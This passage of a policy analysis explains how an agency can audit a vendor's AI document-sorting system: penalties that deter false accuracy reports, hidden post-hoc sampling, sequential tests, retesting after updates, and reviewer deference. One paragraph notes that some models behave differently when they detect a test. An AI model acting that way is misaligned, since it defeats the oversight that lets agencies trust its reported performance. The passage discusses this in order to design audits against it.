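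The chance of detecting a false report, p, is lower than the share of reports the buyer checks, because a check doesn't always catch a false report. The test with 170 documents catches a 90 percent accurate system only about four times in five, so if the buyer checks one report in five, p is about 16 percent. The test also fails some honest vendors, and Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of* that this weakens deterrence too, because honesty saves vendors less if they sometimes pay the penalty anyway. When the buyer checks a share q of reports, and its check catches a share s of false reports and wrongly fails a share w of true ones, the penalty has to be at least g ÷ [q(s − w)].

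| Situation, with one report in five checked | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|
| Checks catch every false report | $500,000 |
| Same, and the agency recovers the bonus | $400,000 |
| Checks catch 80% of false reports | $625,000 |
| Same, and checks wrongly fail 5% of true reports | $667,000 |

These are minimums. Polinsky and Shavell's standard formula divides the harm, rather than the gain, by the chance of detection. If late action on eviction notices cost applicants $300,000, the penalty at a 20 percent chance of detection would be $1.5 million. This formula makes sense for acts whose benefits sometimes exceed their harm, because violators then go ahead only when their gain exceeds the harm. A false performance report has no benefit that could justify its harm, so the agency mainly needs to make lying unprofitable.

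In theory, a buyer could save money by checking very rarely and imposing very large penalties. But a small vendor may be unable to pay them, and vendors that dislike risk may not bid or may charge more. Courts may also refuse to enforce a contract penalty far larger than the buyer's likely loss. The profits a vendor would lose if the agency didn't renew its contract can count toward F, but only if the agency has an alternative to that vendor.

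Checking more frequently is often more practical. If the vendor makes the same false claim every quarter and the agency has a 20 percent chance of detecting it each time, the chance of at least one detection in a year is 59 percent. A penalty of about $170,000 would then be enough to outweigh the year's bonus. The vendor's estimate of its chances of being caught also matters, so the agency should announce how many reports it checks, but not which ones.

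The agency can also reduce the penalty when a vendor admits a false figure before anyone finds it. If the full penalty is $500,000 and the chance of detection is 20 percent, Polinsky and Shavell's approach would set the reduced penalty slightly below $100,000. Admitting the error then costs slightly less than the expected penalty for hiding it, so deterrence hardly changes and the agency learns of the problem sooner. No penalty will deter a vendor that sincerely believes its wrong figure, but checking is still useful then because it corrects the figure.

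### Designing a backcheck for an AI system

Federal guidance directs agencies to do this kind of testing but leaves much of the design to them. M-25-21, a White House memorandum on using AI, requires realistic tests before agencies use high-impact systems and continued monitoring afterward. The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, calls for plans with measurable outcomes and a more active role for government staff. Neither sets a sample size. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

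The agency first has to establish the correct answers against which to check the system. It should write down what makes a document urgent, with examples, and have two caseworkers apply the rule separately without seeing the system's answers. Relying on a single reader can make the system look worse than it is. If the system is right on 95 percent of documents and the reader on 97 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only 92.3 percent. The vendor could fairly object that the reader made some of the errors counted against the system.

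A second AI system could label documents much faster, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) warns that a labeler that mistakes failures for successes can invalidate a test's statistical guarantee. Correcting for these errors is possible but requires more cases. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes having an AI model judge every case, sending a random selection to people within a fixed budget, and using their answers to correct the AI-based estimate.

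People can also focus on the labels that matter most. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) studied a scheme that bases payments on wildlife observations, and greatly reduced the number of expert checks by prioritizing the labels that most affected the result. If the benefits contract penalized a missed urgent document ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the agency could prioritize in the same way by reading more unflagged documents.

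The agency should keep the vendor from knowing in advance which documents are tests, and the simplest way is to choose them after the system has answered. If the agency stores every document along with the system's answer, it can draw its sample from the whole quarter once the quarter ends. The vendor then can't give the test documents special treatment. This also deals with models that behave differently when they detect a test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists that behavior among the difficulties of monitoring AI.

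If the agency has to submit test documents while the system is running, it should choose the dates at random. A one in five chance of a test each month would leave about 7 percent of years without any test. The agency could instead test in one randomly chosen month of every quarter and keep a one in five chance of another test in each of the other months. Without that chance of another test, the vendor would know after the first one that no more were coming until the next quarter.

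An agency that recalculates an ordinary test after every document and stops at the first bad result will accuse honest vendors more than 5 percent of the time. Newer methods account for this repeated checking. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) found that such an audit can sometimes reach a sound conclusion after as few as 20 observations. Early conclusions are most likely when a system is much worse than its vendor claims, so the agency should still budget for a full sample.

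The agency needs a new test whenever the vendor installs a new version. Drawing on workshops with more than 200 experts, Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to test or which changes should trigger a retest. Repeating the six-group test after each monthly update would take 2,244 hours a year, more than a full-time job. For routine updates, caseworkers could read only the documents on which the old and new versions disagree.

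The agency shouldn't use the old test documents to show that the vendor has fixed a problem, because a vendor that has seen the list of mistakes could fix only those. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require fresh labels after any redesign that uses the earlier results. NIST's *New Report* similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. One version can clearly beat another on the fixed set even when the evidence is too weak to show that it will do better on next month's documents.

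### Where more checking doesn't help

Some documents have no agreed right answer. One caseworker might treat a landlord's angry letter as urgent, while another waits for a formal notice. Suppose the caseworkers agree on 150 of the 170 documents, and the system is right on 143 of those. As with ShotSpotter's unsettled alerts, accuracy could be anywhere from 84 to 96 percent, depending on how the agency counts the other 20. A larger sample would have the same problem. The agency would do better to clarify its rule, or to report the disputed documents separately and apply the 95 percent standard only to the rest.

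Other outcomes take too long to measure. The agency wants to prevent evictions, but it may take a year or more to learn whether a family kept its home, and the vendor may have replaced the model several times by then. The agency can measure how quickly caseworkers read urgent documents, but that speed may be a weak predictor of evictions, just as early job placements were a poor predictor of later employment. To find out whether the system prevents evictions, the agency would also need a comparison group, since rents and the economy affect evictions too.

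Reviewers can also defer to the system. If caseworkers see its answer first and accept half of its mistakes, a true error rate of 10 percent will look like 5 percent, the rate the vendor claims. A larger sample would only make the agency more confident in the wrong number. To measure this effect, the agency can randomly hide the system's answer from some reviewers and compare how many errors each group finds. Ho and colleagues describe a similar use of randomly held-out cases to measure how AI assistance affects decisions. Asking reviewers whether they like the system can't replace this test. In a randomized trial in Colorado, reviewers gave positive feedback on an AI tool that helped them gather facts for benefits claims, but the tool didn't save time.

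For some uses, a full test takes more staff time than it could save. Suppose the agency also uses the sorting system for 10,000 pieces of internal mail a year, and each mistake wastes five minutes of an employee's time. If accuracy is 90 percent instead of 95, the extra 500 mistakes waste about 42 hours a year, while a single six-group test takes 187 hours. A log of complaints and occasional checks of 20 items would be enough. A missed eviction notice might also take a caseworker only five minutes to refile, but by then the family could have lost its home. Ho and colleagues suggest basic performance measures for every AI project, continuing quality checks for those that need more, and pilots or randomized trials for those with the highest stakes.
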